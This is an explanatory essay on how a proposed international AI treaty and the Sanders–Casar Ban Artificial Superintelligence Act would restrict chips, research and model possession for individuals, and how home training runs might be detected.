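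The treaty would ask governments to make reasonable efforts to watch for private buyers who assemble larger clusters from single chips. Scher and colleagues considered registering every sale of a chip as powerful as an H100 but decided against it, because they didn't expect many such chips to be unaccounted for after inspectors had counted the clusters. The treaty's chip rules, though strict, would therefore not affect most individuals.

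The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms would keep forcing the chip limit down. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to the equivalent of one RTX 4090 in about three and a half years. Scher and colleagues themselves think that, without limits on research, any inspection system that wasn't "draconian" would last only a few years before ordinary computers became dangerous.

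They give two further reasons. The first is that a single discovery can bring years' worth of progress at once, as when the transformer reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, and it may come without warning. The second is that approaches other than today's neural networks could need much less compute from the start, as Byrnes expects. The treaty would restrict research into such approaches, more efficient training methods, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would stay legal if it didn't make AI more capable in general.

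The research rules would be much harder on individuals than the chip rules. Countries would have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or were working on closely related ones, and could monitor their "employment status and whereabouts". Each country would set penalties strong enough to deter violations. Scher and colleagues mention the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a possible model for severe penalties. It allowed the death penalty for people who revealed nuclear secrets with treasonous intent.

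Some provisions would make this less intrusive. A researcher's own government could sit in on the interviews to prevent misconduct, and reports would leave out as much private information as possible. Scher and colleagues also cite approvingly a centre founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, which suggests that monitored researchers could also be paid. But only states can use the treaty's procedure for settling disputes. A researcher could ask officials whether a project was allowed, and would have to go to domestic courts to challenge the answer.

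Scher and colleagues admit that the rules might miss the most worrying cases. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project, but a new kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Controlling chips would no longer help then, and a government that took the danger seriously would be tempted to monitor more researchers more closely. Still, the treaty shows that chip rules could be kept light by burdening tens of thousands of people rather than everyone with a computer, provided that the research rules come early enough to work.

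### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit

Sanders and Casar's bill instead bases its main prohibitions on what an AI system can do. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would permanently ban AI with superhuman abilities and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, after which developers would need federal approval to deploy such systems. The bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress.

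Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence would also prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill's definition of such a characteristic as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. One of the six is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and another concerns hacking into computers. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that someone meant to break the law.

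Reason argues that this would outlaw existing AI, and the sponsors' press release supports the argument. In it, they wrote that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The article is mainly about AI companies, but the word "possess" matters more for individuals. The best models that people can download are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so someone who keeps one on a home computer might possess a forbidden system, and could be prosecuted if they knew about the danger and ignored it. A court might read the law more narrowly, or the new department might tolerate older models.

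In the sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar also include systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach human-level abilities. Whether a modification is easy depends on what other people have discovered, so a file on someone's disk could become illegal without anyone changing it.

Unlike a compute threshold, a ban like this would not become outdated as algorithms improved, because a system that met the definition would be illegal whether it came from a data centre or a home computer. But the ban would also apply to people with ordinary computers as soon as those computers were good enough, whereas a compute threshold leaves them alone, at least for a while. Casar has since suggested starting with a narrower bill against AI that builds better AI. This would cover fewer systems, but it could raise the same difficulty for people at home if it also banned possession.

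### Finding a training run in a private home

Enforcing any such ban would require detecting training runs at home, which leave few traces. Electricity use is the most obvious. A gaming PC that draws 600 watts around the clock uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours a year, half as much as an average American household. That would stand out on a bill, but so would charging an electric car or heating a swimming pool.

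American police have used such clues against people who grew cannabis under lamps. In 1992 federal agents in Oregon pointed a heat camera at Danny Kyllo's house and used the images, his electricity bills and tips from informants to get a search warrant. They found more than 100 plants. In 2001 the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that using the camera without a warrant was an unlawful search, because it revealed what was happening inside a home. The ruling would give some protection to people who train AI at home, and to gamers, whose graphics cards give off the same heat.

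Enforcers could use software to search computers without visiting anyone. An operating system could look for signs of AI training and report them, much as Apple planned in 2021 to have iPhones check photos for known images of child abuse before uploading them. Apple gave up the plan in 2022 after critics warned that governments could demand searches for other material. A new training run has no fixed fingerprint to match, as a known image does, so the software would have to infer what people were doing, and its mistakes would send the police to scientists, students and game developers. Anyone determined to train a forbidden model could install a different operating system, unless the law also required computers to run only signed code.
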